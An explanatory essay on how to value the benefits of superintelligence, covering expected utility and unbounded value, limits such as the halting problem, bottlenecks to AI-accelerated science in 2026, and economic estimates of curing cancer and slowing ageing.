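# The value of what superintelligence could solve, and whether that value can be unbounded

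## What does it mean to value solutions to problems nobody can solve yet?

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including science. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes it slightly differently, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. On either description, most of its value would lie in what it could do for people. It might cure diseases, slow or reverse ageing, end poverty, or answer unsolved scientific questions. Economists and philosophers have tried to quantify such benefits, and they disagree about whether the value has an upper limit.

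Estimates of these benefits matter when deciding whether and when to launch superintelligence. A launch may bring the benefits, or it may bring a catastrophe that at worst kills everyone. Companies and governments can also change the launch date. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people meanwhile die of illnesses it might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain and want a global ban on advanced AI. People who agree on the chance of disaster could still disagree about the launch if they value success differently.

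### Comparing risky options

People usually compare risky options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a government can launch superintelligence now or wait ten years. One citizen faces three possible outcomes. If cures arrive in time, she lives 100 more years. If they arrive too late or never, she lives an ordinary 25 more years. If a catastrophe kills her, that counts as zero years whenever it happens, to keep the example simple. All these figures are invented.

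| Option | Cures in time (100 years) | Ordinary lifespan (25 years) | Catastrophe (0 years) | Expected years | Expected utility (square root of years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 60% | 10% | 30% | 62.5 | 6.5 |
| Wait ten years | 50% | 35% | 15% | 58.75 | 6.75 |

Launching now gives her 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 25 = 62.5 expected years. Waiting halves the risk of catastrophe but raises the chance that she misses the cures, and gives her 58.75. Launching now is therefore better when counted in years.

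That calculation treats the hundredth year as worth exactly as much as the first. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* attaches the same kind of condition to a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The toss has an expected value of $4.50, provided the gambler cares equally about each dollar whether rich or poor. Many people don't value every dollar, or every year, equally. A utility function can represent their preferences by assigning each outcome a number that shows how good it is for choices under risk. If the citizen's utility is the square root of her remaining years, then 100 years score 10, 25 years score 5, and the last column of the table applies. Waiting then has the higher expected utility, even though the probabilities are unchanged.

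The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that multiplying all utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change which option is best. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful. Philosophers disagree about whether utilities measure something real, such as how strongly a person desires an outcome or how good it is, or are just a convenient summary of the person's preferences. Depending on the view, a ceiling on utility could be a limit on how good things can get, or only a fact about which gambles people are willing to take.

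### Three kinds of unsolvable problem

People call a problem unsolvable for very different reasons, and the reason affects what a solution can contribute to an expected value.

Some problems are just ones that nobody has solved yet. Until recently the best-known example in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. It was one of dozens of open problems that AI, or people with heavy AI help, settled within a few months, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Many others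 remain open. OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to one model and in October 2026 released results on 372 of them, leaving roughly nine in ten without a result, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). But one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether a problem can be solved at all, since attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed for more than a century and a half before one succeeded.

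Other problems have a known solution method that needs too much time or computing power, or they run into the laws of physics. RSA, a common encryption scheme, relies on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone could find those primes by trying one divisor after another, but it would take far more time than anyone has. Zhang (2026) argues in *What AI Cannot Solve* that AI threatens such schemes more through new mathematical techniques than through extra computing power, so a problem that seems to need more resources may instead need a new idea. No technique, however, will send a message faster than light. Practical goals also face delays. Bostrom expects that treatments devised by AI systems just short of superintelligence would still need long clinical trials, and then more time to reach the whole world. Genewein and colleagues insist that a superintelligence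 would not be omnipotent, and they decline to assume that it could cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

Mathematicians have proved that some tasks are impossible for any algorithm, however fast the computer. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If an algorithm could always predict this correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. The prediction for that program would always be wrong, so no such algorithm can exist.

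Hilbert's tenth problem is unsolvable for the same reason. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has whole-number solutions. The equation x² + y² = 25 has one (3 and 4), while x² = 2 has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that every program has a corresponding equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. The method Hilbert wanted would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist, although for seventy years it had seemed that someone clever enough might find it.

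These theorems rule out only a method that is right every time, and Zhang stresses that individual cases may still be solvable. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is limited in a similar way. Any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Stronger axioms may settle a particular statement of this kind, though they will leave others open.

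An infallible halting predictor adds nothing to an estimate of benefits, because the probability of building one is zero. However, a tool that gave correct answers for most programs engineers actually write could be worth a great deal. Nobody has proved that ageing or poverty is incurable, so the estimate should give a cure for either some probability above zero, though how much is a matter of judgement. Bostrom assumes in his models that a successful launch would bring rejuvenation medicine, while Genewein and colleagues do not make that assumption.

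### Very large, unbounded, infinite and undefined value

Four claims about the size of a benefit sound alike and have quite different consequences.

The mildest claim is that the value is very large. If every year counts equally, 1,400 more years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 more years. This gain is still finite, so we can use it in expected-value calculations.

A value can be very large and still be bounded, meaning that no outcome can exceed a certain ceiling, however much of the good it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the example of a man who enjoys chocolate ice cream up to 32 tablespoons and gets nothing extra from 64. Value can also approach a ceiling gradually. If the first extra century of life were worth 50 units, the next 25, the next 12.5 and so on, every century would add something, but the total would never reach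 100.

Value is unbounded if there is no maximum amount of it. For example, if each further happy year adds the same value, however many came before it, then the value of a life is unbounded. Every life of finite length would still have a finite value, but a longer happy life could always be worth more. Unbounded value can still cause problems, because some gambles have an infinite expected value even though every prize is finite. The best known is the St Petersburg gamble, in which the prizes double without end.

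An outcome has infinite value if it is worth more than any finite amount. Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God's existence relies on this idea, with salvation as "an infinity of infinitely happy lives". Standard decision theory excludes such outcomes through an axiom called continuity. If you prefer salvation to $1, and $1 to nothing, continuity requires that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good to you as a certain $1. No such gamble exists if salvation is infinitely good, because any chance of it, however slight, is better than the dollar, and a zero chance is worse. Hájek and Jackson point out that unbounded value alone does not violate continuity, though philosophers still dispute whether utility must have an upper limit.

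An expected value is undefined when the sum of values times probabilities has no definite total. The standard example is the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss wins $2, heads on the second loses $2, heads on the third wins about $2.67, heads on the fourth loses $4, and so on with ever larger wins and losses. Multiplied by their probabilities, these payoffs contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they approach about 0.69. If each gain is followed by two losses instead, the same terms approach about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nothing in the game makes one order the right one, so the game has no expected value, even though every payoff is finite.

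Hájek and Jackson show that even a finite value can outweigh everything else in a calculation. Pascal wanted an argument that would move anyone who gives God's existence a probability above zero. His audience is finite, so there is a smallest such probability among them, and a large enough finite prize outweighs the alternatives even for the person with that probability. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, so a critic who shows that its benefits must be finite has not yet shown that they could not dominate the decision.

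### Units, and whose benefits count

Adding up benefits requires a unit. Economists often use money, asking what people would pay for an improvement or for a lower risk of death. A simpler method is to count lives. About 170,000 people die every day, by the figure Bostrom uses, or roughly 62 million a year. Counting lives treats the deaths of a child and a ninety-year-old as equal losses, while counting life-years gives the child's death more weight because the child loses many more years. Neither unit measures how good those years are, so health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which weights each year of life by its quality. Welfare is broader and covers how well people's lives go in every respect. The choice of unit can affect whether value appears to have a ceiling, because a person's income might grow a thousandfold while her welfare barely changes.

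The value of a solution also depends on whose benefits we count. On the person-affecting view, we count only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, we also count the interests of people whose existence depends on our choice.

The two views can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose that launching now would prevent every ordinary death over the next ten years, about 620 million, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. In a world of about 8 billion people, that reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation, so on the person-affecting view waiting loses far more lives than it saves. Now suppose that a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. One percentage point of that is 10 billion, so on the impersonal view waiting is far better. Bostrom works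 from the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. A preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that an all-things-considered judgment about the best date would have to include factors that the paper leaves out.

Even if we count only people alive today, the case for launching superintelligence depends heavily on how much it would extend their lives. Bostrom's simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff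 would drop to 33%.

These figures are calculated by valuing every year equally, so the cutoff approaches 100% as lives get longer. But if no life, however long, could be worth more than four times those first 40 years, the cutoff could never rise above 75%. The case for accepting a risky launch therefore depends on how large the benefits would be and whether their value has a limit.

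## Which unsolved problems could superintelligence solve, and would solving them help people?

The value of a successful launch depends on what a superintelligence could do that people can't, and on how soon the results would reach anyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out an influential optimistic view in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Since then, AI has solved enough open problems to test part of that view.

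### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves little. He proposed looking at intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with each task and what else the task requires.

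His essay names five things that can limit the returns. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, so experiments take time. Researchers may lack data. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no amount of thought predicts them well. People impose limits through laws, caution and habit. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for design and eight for testing. If an AI designs it in a day, development still takes about eight years, so it is only about 1.25 times as fast. In general, if intelligence cannot shorten a share s of the original time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so the steps that intelligence can't shorten must take up at most a tenth of the original time.

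That limit applies to each drug separately. If an AI designed ten good drugs in the time people need to design one, researchers could test all ten at once, given enough laboratories and volunteers, and patients would have ten drugs eight years later. Slow testing therefore delays the benefits without necessarily shrinking them. Running projects side by side helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

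Amodei imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He predicted that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and thought this might eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thought the AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

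*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reaches a similar figure based on the growth of research effort. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, overall research effort would grow far faster than it does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development.

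### What holds a problem up

Intelligence helps most when the only thing missing is an idea, and nobody has to build a machine, recruit volunteers or ask for permission. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, which concerns whether certain polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another always have an inverse that is also made of polynomials. An AI model resolved it on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, and others had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026).

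Particle physicists have many theories about what lies beyond the known particles, but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might spot a pattern that everyone had missed or design a more informative experiment, but someone would still have to build the equipment and run it.

Medicine needs ideas too, but testing them takes much of the time. An early step in drug design is to design a protein that binds to a chosen target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude models succeeded with 14 of 15 targets, each of which would historically have taken a specialist weeks or months. Researchers must then find out whether a drug is safe and works in people. If a harmful side effect appears only after three years, somebody has to take the drug for three years before researchers can detect it. A superintelligence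 could prevent many wasted trials by choosing candidates that rarely fail, but doctors would still have to wait for the results unless it could predict them almost perfectly.

Solving other problems requires a scarce material. One common type of machine for making hydrogen from water relies on iridium, and mines produce less than ten tonnes of the metal a year. A better chemist might find a design that uses little iridium or none. If no substitute works, that leaves recycling and new mines, which depend more on money and years of construction than on intelligence.

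Problems caused by conflicting interests are harder to solve through intelligence alone. Suppose cutting carbon emissions would cost a country $100 million and save the world $1 billion, but only $20 million of the savings would go to that country. Every country in that position would rather leave the cuts to others, even if they all understand that the world would benefit. If AI brought the cost below $20 million, each country would make the cut out of self-interest. Technology is less useful when two countries want the same piece of land.

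Even a superintelligence could not solve problems that are mathematically impossible to solve, such as the halting problem and Hilbert's tenth problem. A method for checking whether any given program ever does some forbidden thing would be very useful, but it is also impossible, because it could be used to solve the halting problem. Engineers can partly get around this limit by writing programs in a restricted form that makes the check possible, or by proving that a particular program is safe. A superintelligence could do this far more often than people can.

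Chaotic systems set another firm limit. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow until they swamp the prediction. Suppose the error doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate, or about ten doublings, would then extend the forecast by only twenty days. A cleverer forecaster with the same instruments cannot recover details that the instruments never recorded. Amodei accepted this limit, writing that even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead. But the limit applies to detailed predictions, such as whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year. It's still safe to predict that July will be warmer there than January.

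### The record in 2026

Mathematics comes closest to a pure test of intelligence. djbinder ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' older study of the normal pace, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that roughly half were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, about one conjecture in 300 would be resolved every six months, compared with nearly one in three on djbinder's list, a roughly ninetyfold difference. However, the lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own.

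OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems in the October release, and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Laboratory science has sped up much less. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

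Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of it this way. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. All these figures are scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

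Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions, also suggests that physical work is the obstacle. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), notes that scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. In the analysis's economic model, AI's present abilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every non-physical step, output would rise by a factor of at most 15 or 16. Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. A sixteenfold increase would be more than enough for a century of progress in a decade, but it applies to two fields that need very little laboratory work.

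So far, then, Amodei has been right about where intelligence would produce results first. His medical forecast is still untested, because its five to ten years begin when sufficiently powerful AI arrives, and it isn't clear that it has. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When leading AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

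### Why people are not yet much better off

The US economy shows little sign of a jump in living standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. For comparison, Codreanu and colleagues put growth in US output per person at roughly 2% a year over the last 150 years.

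These figures show modest gains so far, but they are weak evidence about later gains. The productivity figure covers the third quarter, which ended before OpenAI released its 372 results and before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Output per hour is also a poor measure of welfare. A cure for a rare fatal disease might hardly change it, even if patients valued the cure very highly.

A more important reason is that most of the famous problems AI has solved have no immediate use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used throughout digital technology. The improvement is so slight that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Another result, on the Riemann zeta function,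 removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but Leech and colleagues point out that the random versions are already fast. Mathematicians care about these problems for other reasons, and the number of papers that mention a problem is a poor guide to how many people its solution would help.

Aaronson expects practical value to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. When he wrote in October, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. Such delays are common and can last decades. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity brought American factories their largest productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around it. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In their view, a technology can transform society and still be "normal"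 in the way electricity was.

People can also hold back a solution that already works by resisting it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

In a survey by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of the scientists who responded expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they probably already viewed AI more favourably than most scientists. Liao and colleagues also caution that speeding up some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

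### The sceptical case

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, argues that no one's reasons for expecting such benefits are strong enough to justify large risks. It mainly criticizes the proposal to accept more climate damage now from AI development's energy use in the hope that a superintelligence will later repair the climate.

The chapter argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that a system that excels on some may be poor on others. A system that excelled on all of them might need so much computing power and time that its answers came too late. A more limited system would be quicker but might lack the abilities the problem required. The chapter also finds no good reason to assume that fluency with language can turn into scientific creativity.

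In 2026, language models solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, typically within hours. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier doubt about creativity, at least in mathematics, and they weaken the worry about computing time. It is still unclear whether similar systems would be as good at persuading governments or running a hospital.

The chapter's point about coordination holds even if AI is powerful. Poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require many parties to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and fit within limited time and resources, and there may be none that meets all three conditions. But requiring a solution to be acceptable to everyone is very demanding. Governments agreed to phase out the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer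 even though some manufacturers objected. A partial solution can also be worth having, such as a policy that ended half of extreme poverty.

A defender of rapid development could reply that the future benefits are large enough to outweigh any harm today. The chapter's answer is that their size doesn't matter if we have no good reason to expect them. That would be true if the benefits had zero probability, but if their probability is only low, their size still matters, and both sides need to say how low it is.

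Further AI progress would not so easily undermine the sceptical argument of Kapoor and colleagues, because they expect that progress to continue. They call AI transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They criticise people who think superintelligence will sweep all obstacles aside, citing as an example Amodei's prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay discusses the obstacles at length. He disagrees with them about how quickly the obstacles would give way.

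Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who treat today's institutions as fixed. Someone who objects that clinical trials, not drug discovery, slow medicine down is right about the bottleneck. But Kapoor and colleagues treat this as only the "starting point", and next ask how to make drug testing faster.

### Could superintelligence loosen the bottlenecks?

Amodei replies to the sceptics that other factors would hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that it would find more and more ways around them, though never around the laws of physics. Simulations might replace some experiments, and robots might run many of the rest. Cheap clean energy would make it easier for countries to agree on emissions. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could help people negotiate, cooperate and govern better.

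Some delays have little to do with biology and should be easier to remove. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the results of their final trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have contributed. An AI could have read the trial data in minutes, but the delay would have remained unless officials changed the schedule.

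Replacing laboratory work looks harder. Simulating larger and more complex experiments requires more complex models, and Hall reports that the data to train them are hard to get. Researchers would have to collect much of that data through the same slow experiments the simulations are meant to replace. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. A superintelligence might design far better laboratories, but people or machines would still have to build them. Research would probably speed up modestly at first, then more as the new equipment came into use.

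Human decision-making may be the hardest limit to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the time to think about nuclear weapons or new medicines, and would have made more serious mistakes. AI advisers could help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions. Some of the delay also protects people. A drug safety trial is slow partly because patients want evidence before they take the drug. Using AI to skip the trial would remove that protection unless the AI could supply equally good evidence.

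For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start removing unnecessary obstacles before superintelligence arrives. People would keep dying during any lag between a discovery and its widespread use, just as they would during a delay in launching superintelligence. Governments could start shortening that lag now by speeding up clinical trials, without taking any of the risks of a launch.

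## What are cures and much longer lives worth?

Cures for cancer and ageing have no market price, so economists estimate their value from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or accept for small increases.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose workers will take on an extra one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident only if the job pays $500 a year more. For every 10,000 such workers, employers pay an extra $5 million a year, and on average one more worker dies each year. Economists call this $5 million the value of a statistical life. The example comes from Murphy and Topel's *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006). Researchers also infer this value from the prices of products that make fatal injuries less likely.

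The figure is an exchange rate between money and small risks. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $5 million.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. At that value, a $100 million road scheme that prevents ten deaths is worth building. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency used about $11.7 million per life until it stopped counting the lives its air-pollution rules save. Leaving those lives out has the same effect as valuing them at zero. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing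 Benefits* calls the agency's arguments unsupported.

Money values also depend on income. Murphy and Topel calculate that a 1% rise in people's income raises the amount they would pay for a year of life by more than 1.33%. The method therefore puts a lower value on the same cure in a poor country, even though patients there lose as many years to the disease.

### A cure for cancer

To value a cure, Murphy and Topel first work out what each year of life is worth. A year's value includes a person's income, free time, and the enjoyment she gets from her spending beyond what it costs her. They set the average value of remaining life between ages 25 and 55 at $6.3 million, the figure American regulators then used. On that basis, a year of life is worth most at around age 50, when it exceeds $350,000. By 80, it is worth less than half as much.

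Next they calculate how a lower death rate from cancer would change a person's chance of being alive in each later year. They multiply each change by the value of that year, give later years less weight, and add up the results for everyone in the United States, including people not yet born. They estimate that a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, a 10% cut $4.7 trillion and a complete cure about $50 trillion, in 2004 dollars.

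Cures also make each other more valuable, because someone who survives a heart attack at 60 can benefit from a cancer treatment at 70. Murphy and Topel find that the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by about 18%. If a superintelligence cured several diseases at once, adding up separate estimates of each cure's value would therefore understate their total value.

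However, these estimates leave out the cost of treatment, which can be large. Gains in Americans' life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 were worth $95 trillion, but growth in medical spending offset 36% of that. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the extra years, although the comparison ignores improvements in their quality of life. Coey (2026) suggests that AI could make radical life extension possible but expensive, in which case people would spend a much larger share of their income on health.

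*The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, a newer working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that ending cancer deaths in the United States from 2030 would be worth $197 trillion over 35 years. It would prevent 30.7 million deaths and save 380 million years of life, so each year of life saved would be worth about $518,000. The two estimates for a cure aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and use different values of a statistical life.

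### Slower ageing

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) adapts Murphy and Topel's model to estimate what Americans would pay to age more slowly. It sets the average value of a statistical life at $11.5 million and compares several ways of living longer. In one, people die later but their health declines as early as it does now, like the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*. In another, ageing itself slows, so people also stay healthy for longer. The table shows what a 40-year-old would pay for successive extra years of life expectancy.

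| Extra year | Health declines as it does now | Ageing slows |
|---|---|---|
| First | $199,000 | $334,000 |
| Tenth | $149,000 | $286,000 |
| Twentieth | $106,000 | $236,000 |
| Thirtieth | $74,000 | $190,000 |

Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, partly because it lies further in the future and people give distant benefits less weight. The decline is gentler when ageing slows, because longer life and good health make each other more valuable. Whether successive gains lose value also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Each further year of life requires a larger proportional cut in death rates. When Scott and colleagues measure progress as the percentage slowdown in ageing, successive improvements become more valuable.

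Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year of life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion to the American population, and that adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. At a 2% interest rate, the ten-year gain is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of American output in 2019. An earlier study valued a gain of 2.2 years at only $7.1 trillion for people over 51. When Scott and colleagues match most of that study's assumptions, they get $21 trillion for a similar gain, and they attribute the remaining gap to the study's slower, phased improvement in ageing. In *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value*, Felizzi (2026) estimates that one person would pay up to 3.2 million Swiss francs for slower ageing in the most optimistic scenario.

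None of these sums depends on whether AI makes the discovery, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* links health gains to AI progress. Its expert panel expects that if AI progresses rapidly, life expectancy will jump by ten years and there will be over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. If Americans gained those ten years through slower ageing, the gain would be worth roughly the $367 trillion that Scott and colleagues calculate. But many of the forecasters doubt that people would feel more satisfied with their lives.

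### Prices for small risks don't fit large ones

A worker who wants $500 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $2.5 million for a one-in-two risk, even though the payment per unit of risk is the same. If a woman has $2.5 million to spend over her lifetime, and her utility is the square root of that sum if she lives and zero if she dies, then her value of a statistical life for small risks is $5 million, as in the earlier example. As the risk grows, the gap widens between what she would pay to avoid it and what she would demand to accept it.

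| Risk of death | Risk × $5 million | Most she would pay to avoid it | Least she would accept to face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $475,000 | $586,000 |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $1.9 million | $7.5 million |
| 90% | $4.5 million | $2.5 million | $248 million |
| 100% | $5 million | $2.5 million | No sum is enough |

The most a person would pay to avoid a risk of death levels off as the risk rises, because she can't pay more than she has. But the least she would accept to take that risk grows without limit, because money is no use to her if she dies.

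This affects both sides of the case for superintelligence. The $367 trillion for slower ageing is about 17 years of American output. Paying that much would make Americans so poor that they would value each remaining dollar far more, so the figure overstates what they could pay. The estimate of the danger is too low. At $14.2 million for each of 8 billion people, a 10% chance of killing everyone would count as a loss of about $11,000 trillion, roughly a century of world output. People could reasonably demand more than that to accept the risk, and the estimate leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

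Welfare estimates based on these prices are also sensitive to the assumed interest rate. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use the rising value of a statistical life to estimate that Americans' lifetime utility may have grown more than fivefold since 1940. With an interest rate four percentage points higher, the same method would show a fall of more than half. Counting years of life avoids many of these problems, but it still requires deciding how much each year counts.

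### Credit for the time saved

If people would have found a cure later anyway, AI deserves credit only for the years in between. The gain is the number of deaths per year, multiplied by the years of life lost per death and by how many years earlier the cure arrives.

In the American cancer figures, a cure would prevent 30.7 million deaths over 35 years, or about 877,000 a year, and each person saved would live another 12.4 years on average. If AI finds the cure in 2030 and people would otherwise have found it in 2050, the earlier cure prevents 877,000 × 20, or about 17.5 million, deaths and saves about 217 million years of life. At $518,000 per year of life, that is worth about $113 trillion.

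With this correction, the total stops growing at 217 million years of life. Otherwise, AI would get credit for every cancer death prevented after 2030, and the total would grow by about 11 million years of life annually for as long as people existed. A benefit that looks unbounded can therefore be limited because somebody else would have provided it.

Nobody knows when people would find a cure without AI, so the calculation has to average over the possible dates. If the cure is equally likely to come 20 or 100 years later without AI, AI brings it forward by 60 years on average. If there is some chance that people would never find it, the average must also include the endless stream of benefits, multiplied by that chance. The example also assumes that everyone saved from cancer gains only an ordinary old age. Some might survive until a treatment for ageing arrives, and then gain far more than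 12.4 years.

### Lifespans without a ceiling

How much life a cure adds depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that someone still alive dies. For adults today, this rate rises steeply with age, doubling about every seven years in the model that Scott and colleagues fit to American data. Curing one disease therefore adds only a few years on average, because the people it saves soon die of something else.

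If treatment stopped that rise, a person would face the same hazard rate m at every age. Her chance of being alive after t years would be e^(−mt), where e is about 2.718. Adding up these chances over all future times gives her life expectancy:

∫₀^∞ e^(−mt) dt = 1/m

If the yearly risk of death, m, is 1%, life expectancy is 100 years. At 0.1% it is 1,000 years, and at one in a million it is a million years. Life expectancy grows without limit as m falls towards zero, but it is finite unless m is exactly zero.

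Bostrom bases his figure of 1,400 years on the yearly risk of death for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is about 0.05% to 0.08%. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives roughly 1,400. That is an average, and half of the people facing this risk would die within about 970 years. Most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, so raising the average further would require safer surroundings as well as better medicine.

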